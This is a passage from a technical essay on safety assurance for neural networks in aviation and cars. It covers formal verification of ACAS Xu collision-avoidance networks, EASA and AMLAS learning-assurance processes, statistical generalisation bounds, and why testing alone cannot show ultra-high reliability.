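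| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out for 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
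| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network failed to reproduce the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations of property 2 resulted from the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. After a turn, they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Katz and his co-authors accepted this behaviour, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks.

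A more serious objection is that ten properties describe very little of what a collision-avoidance system should do. Property 3 covers only about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space by volume. Property 7 covered the full range of its network's inputs, but it was tested on only one network, and the verifier timed out. Christensen and colleagues prefer an exhaustive check because proofs of selected properties have not established agreement with the whole table. This is a strong argument where a complete table exists.

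However, the volume of a region of the input space is a poor measure of its importance. Close head-on encounters are a tiny part of the space, but a wrong answer there can kill people. Under Principle 1 of the 4+1 principles, engineers must derive requirements from hazards, and they can then focus a proof on the regions that matter most. But nobody can prove that the list of hazards is complete.

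*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) looks for regions to verify automatically, so that an engineer doesn't have to specify them. The method divides labelled examples into clusters until every example in a cluster has the same label. A verifier then checks whether the network gives any other label inside the cluster's region. On a digit-recognition network and an ACAS Xu network, the method found some regions that were completely safe and others that were safe only against particular wrong labels. This widens the coverage, but it assumes that every unlabelled point in a region should have the same label as the examples around it. If a legitimate boundary between two advisories runs through the region, the verifier will report a fault that does not exist.

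### Why the cost can explode

Each split can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex stayed far below this limit. On property 8, for example, its splits were never nested more than 69 deep.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some networks to defeat any verifier. Katz and his co-authors proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take a clause such as "at least one of p, q and r is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can compute it:

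1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A puzzle with n such clauses becomes a network that adds up the n results, and the total can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, including those that no known method solves quickly.

Larger regions also tend to take longer to verify. Reluplex tested local robustness, the property that a network's output stays the same, or nearly the same, for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for a distance of 0.1.

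### What the newest verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on standard sets of problems. One set applied the first four ACAS Xu properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 questions. Three tools answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. They answered the five questions on which Reluplex had timed out. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, now takes less than two minutes, though part of the gain comes from faster hardware.

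Splitting is still essential. One tool entered, a deliberately simple one that computes line-based bounds and never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

The ACAS Xu networks are small, with about 13,000 weights each. In another set of problems, verifiers had to determine whether small pixel changes could alter the labels given by two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. The best tool answered 160 of the 200 questions within 100 seconds each, after the organisers had removed many of the easy ones. Verifiers can therefore handle much larger networks than they could in 2017, but a developer cannot count on an answer to any particular question. Whether robustness to pixel changes is the right property to verify is a separate question about perception.

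### Proof without a reference function

A verifier needs a property to check, but not a table of correct answers. A network can, for example, estimate the remaining useful life of a bearing or pump (the time left before it needs repair or replacement) from a series of sensor readings. Airlines could use the estimate to plan maintenance. The readings have names and ranges, but no exact function gives the right answer for every possible series. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace used such an estimator as the case study in their 2023 report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, known as ForMuLA.

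Collins also contributed three networks of this type to VNN-COMP, with 400 to 800 inputs each. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property for them:

- Robustness limits how far the estimate can move when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5–40%.
- Monotonicity requires the estimate to move in only one direction when certain inputs shift steadily by 5–20%. For example, more wear should never lengthen the predicted life.
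- "If-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in given ranges.

Seven tools settled all 62 properties, proving 45 and refuting 17. Formal verification can therefore work on networks with more than a handful of inputs, as long as someone can specify what conditions the outputs should satisfy.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around points from a test set, so a proof at one point does not cover a different pattern of wear. They also do not show that the estimates are accurate. A network that always predicted 1,000 hours would satisfy both everywhere but be useless. The "if-then" properties can rule out such a network, but they are only as precise as the expected range that engineers can specify. Showing that estimates are accurate within that range still requires evidence from real components.

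### From one answer to a whole encounter

All ten ACAS Xu properties concern a single output, but a collision-avoidance system has to keep two aircraft apart over many outputs. For example, a network could alternate every second between "strong left" and "strong right" when an intruder is straight ahead. It would satisfy property 3 because it never reports "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly more or less straight into the intruder.

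Proving safety over the whole encounter requires a closed-loop analysis, which includes the aircraft's movement as well as the network. One method, reachability analysis, starts with a small region of possible states and uses a verifier to find every advisory the network could give there. It then works out every state the aircraft could reach by the next decision and repeats the process from those states. If no state reached during the encounter is a near mid-air collision, the system is safe under the assumptions of the analysis.

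Uncertainty accumulates over time. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other, each at 200 feet a second, give or take 10, and are between 10,000 and 10,400 feet apart. A second later, the distance is between 9,580 and 10,020 feet, so the range has grown from 400 to 440 feet. After 20 seconds at the same rate, it would be 1,200 feet wide. The computed region can also include states that no real encounter would reach, and these may cause false alarms. Smaller starting regions reduce the problem but require more calls to the verifier.

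Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used this approach on networks for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified open-source systems. They proved that the networks avoided near collisions when the aircraft's movements stayed within stated limits. With looser limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters, some of which required changes to the network or its scores. The result therefore depends on the assumed movements as well as the network.

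The early ACAS Xu networks did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found encounters in which the networks' advice ended in a collision. Reluplex had proved most of the properties it checked about single outputs of this family of networks, so success on such properties is weak evidence that a system avoids collisions.

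Another way to prove safety over an unlimited number of steps is to reason about a single step. Engineers first propose a set of safe states. They then prove that every state in the set respects the safety limits and that one step from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. A system that starts in the set can then never leave it. Ladner and colleagues include 12 problems of this type, in which networks represent the safe set, the controller and the movement of the system. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. These systems had only two to six state variables, and finding a suitable set for a real aircraft may be much harder than checking one.

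### Building the property into the network

Developers can also design a network that cannot violate a given property, no matter how it is trained. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) did this for part of VCAS in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*.

Suppose the output must never be positive when the input lies in a certain region. The developer builds two predictors. G₀ can give any output, while G₁ has a final layer that allows only outputs of zero or less. A function s(x) measures how close the input is to the region. It is 0 inside the region and approaches 1 far away. The combined prediction is:

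F(x) = s(x) G₀(x) + (1 − s(x)) G₁(x)

Inside the region, s is 0, so only G₁ contributes to the output, which cannot be positive. If s is 0.5 at a point outside the region, and the predictors give 4 and −2, the combined output is 1. Training can adjust both predictors and the shape of s without affecting the guarantee.

When rules overlap, the method needs a predictor for each combination of rules that can apply at once. Ten rules could require up to 1,024 predictors, though many combinations may never occur. The allowed outputs for each rule must also form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two allowed outputs is always allowed. Otherwise, averaging two safe predictions could produce an unsafe one.

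Mell and colleagues used the method to enforce "safeability", which forbids any advisory that would leave the aircraft with no safe advisory later. This partly addresses safety over a whole encounter, because it takes future choices into account. They report that, in earlier work, ordinary VCAS networks violated this property in thousands of cases.

| Previous advisory | Accuracy of ordinary network | Accuracy of safe predictor | Violations, ordinary network | Violations, safe predictor |
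|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 96.87% | 96.69% | 0.22% | 0 |
| Climb at 1,500 feet a minute | 93.89% | 94.78% | 0.20% | 0 |

With the guarantee, accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points in one test and rose by 0.89 points in the other. Differences this small may partly reflect chance variation in training, but there is no sign of a large loss of accuracy. The method still depends on a correct description of the unsafe region, which Mell and colleagues approximated conservatively, and its guarantee does not cover rules the developers left out.

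### Whether the proof applies to the software that flies

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The overall winner had one, and another leading tool had 94. A false refutation is fairly easy to catch by running the network on the claimed counterexample, but a false proof is more dangerous because it provides no example to check.

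The competition discourages false proofs by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one. Some of its problems have known answers, and others contain counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. In the longer term, the organisers want each verifier to produce a proof that another program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier. Checkable proofs matter even more now that the AI coding system Claude Code has written most of the second-placed tool, which took two months and had no recorded errors.

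Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers usually store numbers with limited precision. Even the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Reluplex used limited-precision arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and his co-authors acknowledged that these checks made mistakes less likely but did not rule them out.

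The competition used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet its limits exactly. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference software also rounds its results, so verdicts on borderline cases can still change with the software or hardware. At least one entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its proofs when it runs on an ordinary processor.

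Engineers can protect against small differences by proving a stronger property than they need. Suppose a verifier shows that the correct advisory always beats the others by at least 0.01, and a separate analysis shows that rounding on the aircraft's computer changes each score by at most 0.0001. Rounding can then narrow the gap between two scores by at most 0.0002, so the advisory stays the same. This cannot work at a boundary between two advisories, where their scores are equal, so engineers have to show that either advisory is acceptable there.

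Larger differences arise when developers shrink a network after verifying it, such as by storing its weights with fewer digits. They can verify the smaller network separately or prove that its outputs stay close to those of the original. The competition's new format for writing properties makes the second option easier to express because it allows several networks in one formula. Neither proof covers the code around the network. If that code supplies a bearing in degrees to a network trained on radians, the advice may be wrong even though the proofs are correct. Developers therefore still need to test the complete software on the flight computer.

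## The case for one learning-assurance process for all inputs

Exhaustive checks and proofs cannot show that a detector finds pedestrians, because there is no table of right answers for street scenes and no formula for "pedestrian". Supporters of learning assurance would still put the detector through the same planned process as a network trained to reproduce a table. The developers of both components would have to meet the same objectives, using whatever evidence their component allows.

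The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out such a process in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper for companies that want to use learned components in aviation. EASA wants learning assurance to give confidence that a system behaves as intended at an appropriate level of performance, and that its trained models generalise well enough and are robust enough. The University of York has a similar method, AMLAS, for autonomous systems of all kinds. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, are drafting a similar joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

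### Why the same process could serve both

Aviation already relies on the development process to assure ordinary software. Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test a program for that long. Developers therefore trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and they work more rigorously when a failure would do more harm. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why this is hard to do with machine learning. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore give 100% coverage.

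A network that replaces a table has both of these problems, as does a pedestrian detector. The two also share many possible failures that have little to do with their inputs. A team might train on the wrong version of its data, round the weights too coarsely to fit the network on the onboard computer, or install an outdated file. Good records would have shown, for example, which version of the tables was used to train the networks that Boniol and colleagues tested.

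Some components also fit neither category. The remaining-life estimator that Collins Aerospace studied has named inputs with stated ranges, but no reference function. If regulators had one process for formally defined inputs and another for open-ended ones, companies would have to argue over which applied, and would probably favour the cheaper one. With a single process, they can prove some of the estimator's properties and test those that can't be proved.

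A single process need not require the same amount of work in every case. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. For software tools that aviation organisations use, this could mean that a tool needs no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By the same reasoning, a network would need less work if a computer had checked every one of its answers.

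### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides assurance into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that explains how far the evidence supports the safety claims and which assumptions it relies on. Together, these arguments form the safety case for the learned component.

In Stage 1, engineers set the component's safety requirements by working out how it could contribute to the hazards of the whole system. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector might have to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. This requirement would be the same whatever technology the detector used. It can be less demanding if a conventional component provides a backup or a person supervises the system, though Hawkins and colleagues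 warn that people tend to trust automation too much.

Stage 2 turns this into something developers can measure. A pedestrian detector usually draws a box around each person it finds, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest that no box should be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the smallest possible box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the detector's box can be at most 44 by 110. This rule is not enough on its own, because a detector that never drew a box would satisfy it. The team also needs a limit on missed pedestrians, and it must check the whole set of requirements against those from Stage 1. For a collision-avoidance network, it might be enough to require that the system give the table's advisory in every state.

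In Stage 3, the team produces the data. It first writes the data requirements, including how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. It then collects separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification, and checks each against those requirements. In Stage 4, the developers train the model, record their design decisions and run the internal tests.

Stage 5 produces the verification results. The developers do not see the verification data before this stage, so they cannot tune the model to fit it. The team can also use formal proof where a requirement allows it. In Stage 6, engineers install the model in the wider system, test it there and plan for the errors it will still make. After a failure at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. If a detector misses people in the rain, for instance, the developers may need more images taken in rain,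 a different model or a better requirement.

In the argument for the learned component, Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that the engineers gave it the right safety requirements. They leave the justification of this assumption to the safety case for the whole system. A team could therefore complete all six stages correctly and still build an unsafe car if, say, a required distance of 50 metres was too short.

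### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the needs of the whole aircraft to individual pieces of software, then up the right side, testing each piece and finally the whole. EASA's process looks like a W because the team goes down and up twice, first training a model and verifying it, then converting it into software or hardware for the aircraft and verifying that.

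The conversion needs its own tests because the model used in flight, called the inference model, may use different arithmetic and a different processor from the trained model. EASA divides the work as follows.

| Stage | What the applicant must produce | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A plan, safety and performance requirements, the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), and quality requirements for the data | DA-01 to DA-09 |
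| Data management | Separate training, validation and test sets, with evidence of their quality | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Preparation for learning | A description of the model, targets for its performance, and bounds on its generalisation gap | LM-01 to LM-04 |
| Training | A trained model, records of the training, and an assessment of any later compression | LM-05 to LM-07 |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on the test set, checks against requirements, and evidence of stability and robustness | LM-08 to LM-15 |
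| Implementation | An inference model, with an account of every change made in converting it | IMP-01 to IMP-05 |
| Verification of the inference model | Evidence that the conversion did no harm, and new test results, including on the target hardware | IMP-06 to IMP-11 |
| Review of the verification | Confirmation that the data covered the ODD and that the checks covered every requirement | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 |
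| Verification in the full system | Evidence that the component meets each of its requirements | DA-10 |

Developers use the validation set in the second row to compare candidate models, so its score is a less reliable estimate of future performance than the score on an untouched test set. EASA also requires applicants to confirm under LM-02 that the model cannot keep learning in service.

EASA suggests "anticipated means of compliance" for many of the objectives, but an applicant can propose another method. The same objective can therefore lead to very different evidence for a collision-avoidance network and a pedestrian detector, as three of the requirements show.

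### Data that cover the ODD

EASA suggests, among other methods, checking that data are complete by dividing the input space into small boxes and counting the examples in each. The training data for HCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance model, contain every grid point in the table, as a count confirms.

A team could try the same with a pedestrian detector by choosing parameters such as the time of day, the rainfall and the type of road. Ten parameters, each split into five bands, would give 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost 9.8 million. Many would be rare, and a few might be impossible.

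EASA requires applicants to cover every pair of parameters when confirming that they have evaluated the model's performance properly. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, for a total of 1,125 combinations. Each image covers 45 of them, which makes the task manageable. But a test set can cover every pair and still omit a combination of three conditions, such as heavy rain at night on a country road.

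The bands also omit most of what is in an image. EASA suggests standard statistical tests to compare the distributions of simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, but warns that these tests may be too shallow for images and that nobody can codify every possible background. Whether any list of parameters can capture what a network responds to in an image is a separate problem.

EASA managed a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote the final report, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of its publication. One method from the project compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots them, so that engineers can look for empty patches. Another compares data sets sample by sample to check whether,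 for example, the test set resembles the training set. From the project's results, EASA concluded that teams must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, usually, much expert judgment, whereas a short program can assess completeness for the table.

### A quantified guarantee of generalisation

LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on the generalisation gap with a stated confidence level. Christensen and colleagues map their Safety Net method for collision avoidance to this objective and two others, LM-10 and IMP-11. This mapping is their own claim, not an EASA finding.

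For LM-04, the claim is that after the sweep and the corrections, the system's error rate against the table is zero at the grid points, regardless of how often each one occurs, so no confidence level is needed.

A pedestrian detector's developers have to estimate its error rate from a sample. Let p be the true rate in use and p̂ the rate in a test on n images. If the images are independent and come from the same distribution as those in use, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the test is misleading by ε or more:

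P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Suppose the developers will accept a probability of at most δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. A margin of 0.01 then requires about 18,400 images. If the detector fails on 2% of them, the developers can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is between 1% and 3%. A margin of 0.001 requires about 1.84 million images, because a margin ten times narrower needs a hundred times as many.

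The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any error rate. For a detector that fails about 2% of the time, a standard approximation suggests around 750 images would be enough for the wider margin. But 2% is far too high for many safety functions, and much lower error rates need much narrower margins.

The assumptions matter more than the exact number. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes just over ten minutes to produce 18,400 images. Those images would show the same few streets in the same weather, and if the detector missed a pedestrian in one frame, it would probably miss the same person in the next. Because the images are not independent, the formula would greatly overstate how much evidence they provide.

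The test images must also come from the same distribution as the images in use. A random sample of daytime traffic in Lyon does not support a claim about winter traffic in Oslo. Even when the distributions match, the guarantee covers only average performance across all images. If 1% of the test images show cyclists in the rain, that group has about 184 images and a margin of about 10 percentage points.

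Developers can spoil a test set by using it too often. If they try 100 finished models on the same images and keep the best, replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(200/δ) in the formula safely accounts for this selection, but it raises the requirement for the wider margin from 18,400 images to about 41,500. This correction doesn't work if they study the failures and retrain the model to fix them, because the new model then depends on the test images. EASA warns that returning to training in this way may invalidate the test set, in which case the team has to collect a new one.

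There is another kind of bound that does not need a separate test set. It limits the gap between the error on the training data and the error in use, based on how flexible the model is. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. EASA gives this bound for a model trained on N examples:

gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

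Suppose d is 13,000, roughly the number of weights in one of the early ACAS Xu networks. With a million training examples, the bound is about 0.26, so a network with no training errors could still be wrong up to 26% of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.6 billion examples, compared with 18,400 for a separate test.

The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model the training could have produced, including those that merely memorised the examples. A bound from a separate test set has to hold only for the finished model. EASA concludes that complexity bounds for large networks are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of data, though it says sharper ones may be possible. For now, it points applicants towards bounds from a test set, which has to be large.

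### Verification against requirements

Under LM-10, applicants should verify the trained model against its requirements and confirm that the test cases cover every requirement. If the requirement is to reproduce a table, each entry can have its own test, so full coverage means that the system gave the right answer at every grid point. A pedestrian detector can also reach full coverage with at least one test per requirement. The team may test the rule about box size on a few thousand labelled images and report that the requirement is covered, although nearly all the images the detector will process are still untested.

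Proof can strengthen the evidence for the detector, but only for parts of its input space. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. A proof that covers small changes to one street image would not apply to a different image.

Under IMP-11, the team repeats requirements-based tests after installing the inference model in the component. At a minimum, EASA expects tests on the target hardware and tests with realistic connections to the rest of the system, including the sensors that feed the model directly. Running the sweep of a collision-avoidance table on the flight computer would meet the hardware expectation, but it could not reveal a sensor error in the intruder's position. Christensen and colleagues' mapping is therefore weaker for the surrounding system than for the copying itself, where it is strongest.

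EASA's suggested methods do not yet fully fit table copying. For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the training set. The Safety Net reuses every training point for testing, with good reason, because the goal is to memorise the table. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing model, but this only lets applicants generate test data from that model instead of collecting real data. EASA does not mention reusing training points. An applicant could propose exhaustive checking as an alternative method, but would have to explain why a rule designed to prevent memorisation should not apply.

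### The same idea outside aviation

International standards for other industries also vary the evidence to suit the technology. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), *Functional safety and AI systems*, sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can still identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them.
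- Class III covers technology for which they cannot do this either.

A network that copies a complete table probably belongs in Class I, at least at the table's grid points, because ordinary testing can show whether the copy is correct. A pedestrian detector belongs in Class II if engineers can agree on an adequate set of properties and methods, and in Class III if they can't. Supporters and critics of learned perception disagree about whether such a set exists for perception, and the classes don't settle the question. The report also considers how a system uses the technology. A network that makes safety decisions itself needs more assurance than one that only helps engineers during design.

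A technical report gives guidance without setting requirements. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that issued the report, started work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn its guidance into requirements companies can apply.

The standards document for AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*. It builds on the older ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot see into low sun. A detector that misses a pedestrian often belongs under ISO 21448, since nothing in it has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for the AI, which includes deriving its safety requirements, managing its data sets, verifying it, arguing that it is safe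 and monitoring it in use. This life cycle closely resembles AMLAS and has the same gap between requiring adequate data and knowing that the data are adequate.

### Where the aviation rules stood in late 2026

EASA's concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* set up rulemaking task RMT.0742, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this framework to the individual fields of aviation.

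The public had until March 2026 to comment on the first proposal. As of September, EASA had not published its responses and the second proposal was still to come, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

EASA is also revising the concept paper. In June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which people may supervise from a distance or not at all. EASA still described the issue as proposed in its September conference paper.

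EUROCAE (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard to set out industry's best practices for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. SAE will publish the same standard as ARP6983. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, and an SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). But in late October 2026, the committee's page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). The supporting information and worked examples were due in June 2027.

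The delay matters because aircraft cross borders. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally accept the same standards for aviation software, so manufacturers don't have to certify a product in two different ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that without a common standard for machine learning, the extra certification cost could keep the technology out of aircraft altogether.

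### Whether a good process shows that the product is safe

A team can follow every step and still produce a bad model. The FAA has raised a form of this objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the component that actually flies. The FAA would prefer applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of each system and then show that the deployed system meets them:

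- how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

EASA and the York group have a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, because their processes require direct evidence about the product as well as records of how developers made it. Under IMP-08, for example, applicants must measure the inference model's performance on the test set. The records are also needed to interpret such measurements. An error rate of 2% is weak evidence if someone copied half the test images into the training set, and only records of the data can rule that out.

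The FAA's experience supports this. Its test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA its test results and also described the network, its ODD, the training data and the training process. The two agreed on how the network could meet the existing rules. They deliberately chose an easy case, since the pilot makes the decision and a failure would have only minor effects.

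A harder version of the objection concerns the level of performance. LM-04 requires a bound on the generalisation gap but does not specify how small it must be. Applicants set acceptable levels for most such measures themselves, depending on the use. According to the committee's slides for ED-324, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same slides also state that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepted errors. "Correct" can mean right at every grid point for a copied table, but for a pedestrian detector it can only mean that errors are no more frequent than someone has decided to accept. Two components can therefore meet the same objectives even though one is far less reliable.

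The system's safety assessment is supposed to prevent this by setting a threshold that matches the hazard. If a detector must miss no more than one pedestrian in a million, a test with a margin of 0.01 will not meet the requirement, even if the developers followed the process fully. This works only if assessors are willing to reject a component whose developers did everything asked of them but could not collect enough evidence.

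For now, regulators avoid the most difficult cases by limiting what learned components can do. Aviation grades software and hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft ED-324 goes no higher than level C, and EASA has said it will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. This limit is sensible for a pedestrian detector or a camera that guides a landing, because nobody knows how to obtain strong enough evidence for those levels.

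The limit on the permitted level makes less sense for a network that copies a table. SAE International and EUROCAE justify it as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, but an exhaustive check removes most of the uncertainty about whether the copy is faithful. The draft would still apply the same limit to such a network as to a detector tested on a sample of images. If the evidence depends on the type of input, as supporters of a single process propose, the highest permitted level should eventually depend on the strength of that evidence.

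## The case for statistical evidence from operation

A team that follows a learning-assurance process can test a pedestrian detector only in situations it has thought of. A car in service encounters overturned lorries, people in carnival costumes and low sun on wet tarmac as often as they really occur, whether or not the team anticipated them.

Statistical evidence from operation matters most for open-ended inputs. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call the difference between what people want a system to do and what its specification covers the "semantic gap". Tests against the specification cannot find a fault in that gap, but a crash record can, because a crash counts as a failure whether or not a requirement covers it. Operational data also includes each situation at its real frequency, so engineers do not have to estimate an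 operational profile first.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, developers need a test so long that a system with a rate of p would pass it no more than 5% of the time:

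(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 hours therefore requires about 3,000 hours without a failure. The same rule works for miles, flights or individual decisions. It requires much less data than Hoeffding's inequality, but it applies only when there are no failures. A test that allows one failure must be about 4.7/p long, and one that allows two must be about 6.3/p.

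Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For this target, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and their software could not change in that time.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, examined several ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found that none worked. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single unit would fail on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years.

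One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as developers find and fix bugs, then extrapolates. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, and on the fitted curve each fix cut that probability by about three-quarters. If the curve continued to hold, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

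Another shortcut is to test faster than real time, which can work for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing. A car's perception component receives inputs at a similar rate, and someone also has to establish the right answer for each test image.

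Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion about ultra-high reliability in 1993. A failure-free record gives little assurance about future operation. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving the next s hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be 99.9% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, the assessor would need a record of 999,000 failure-free hours.

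According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety equipment, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, although it also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Lower targets are easier to support with evidence from operation. A farm vehicle in a fenced field might be acceptable with one minor failure in 1,000 miles, and 3,000 miles without a failure would support the claim that it meets that target.

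### How far a car would have to drive

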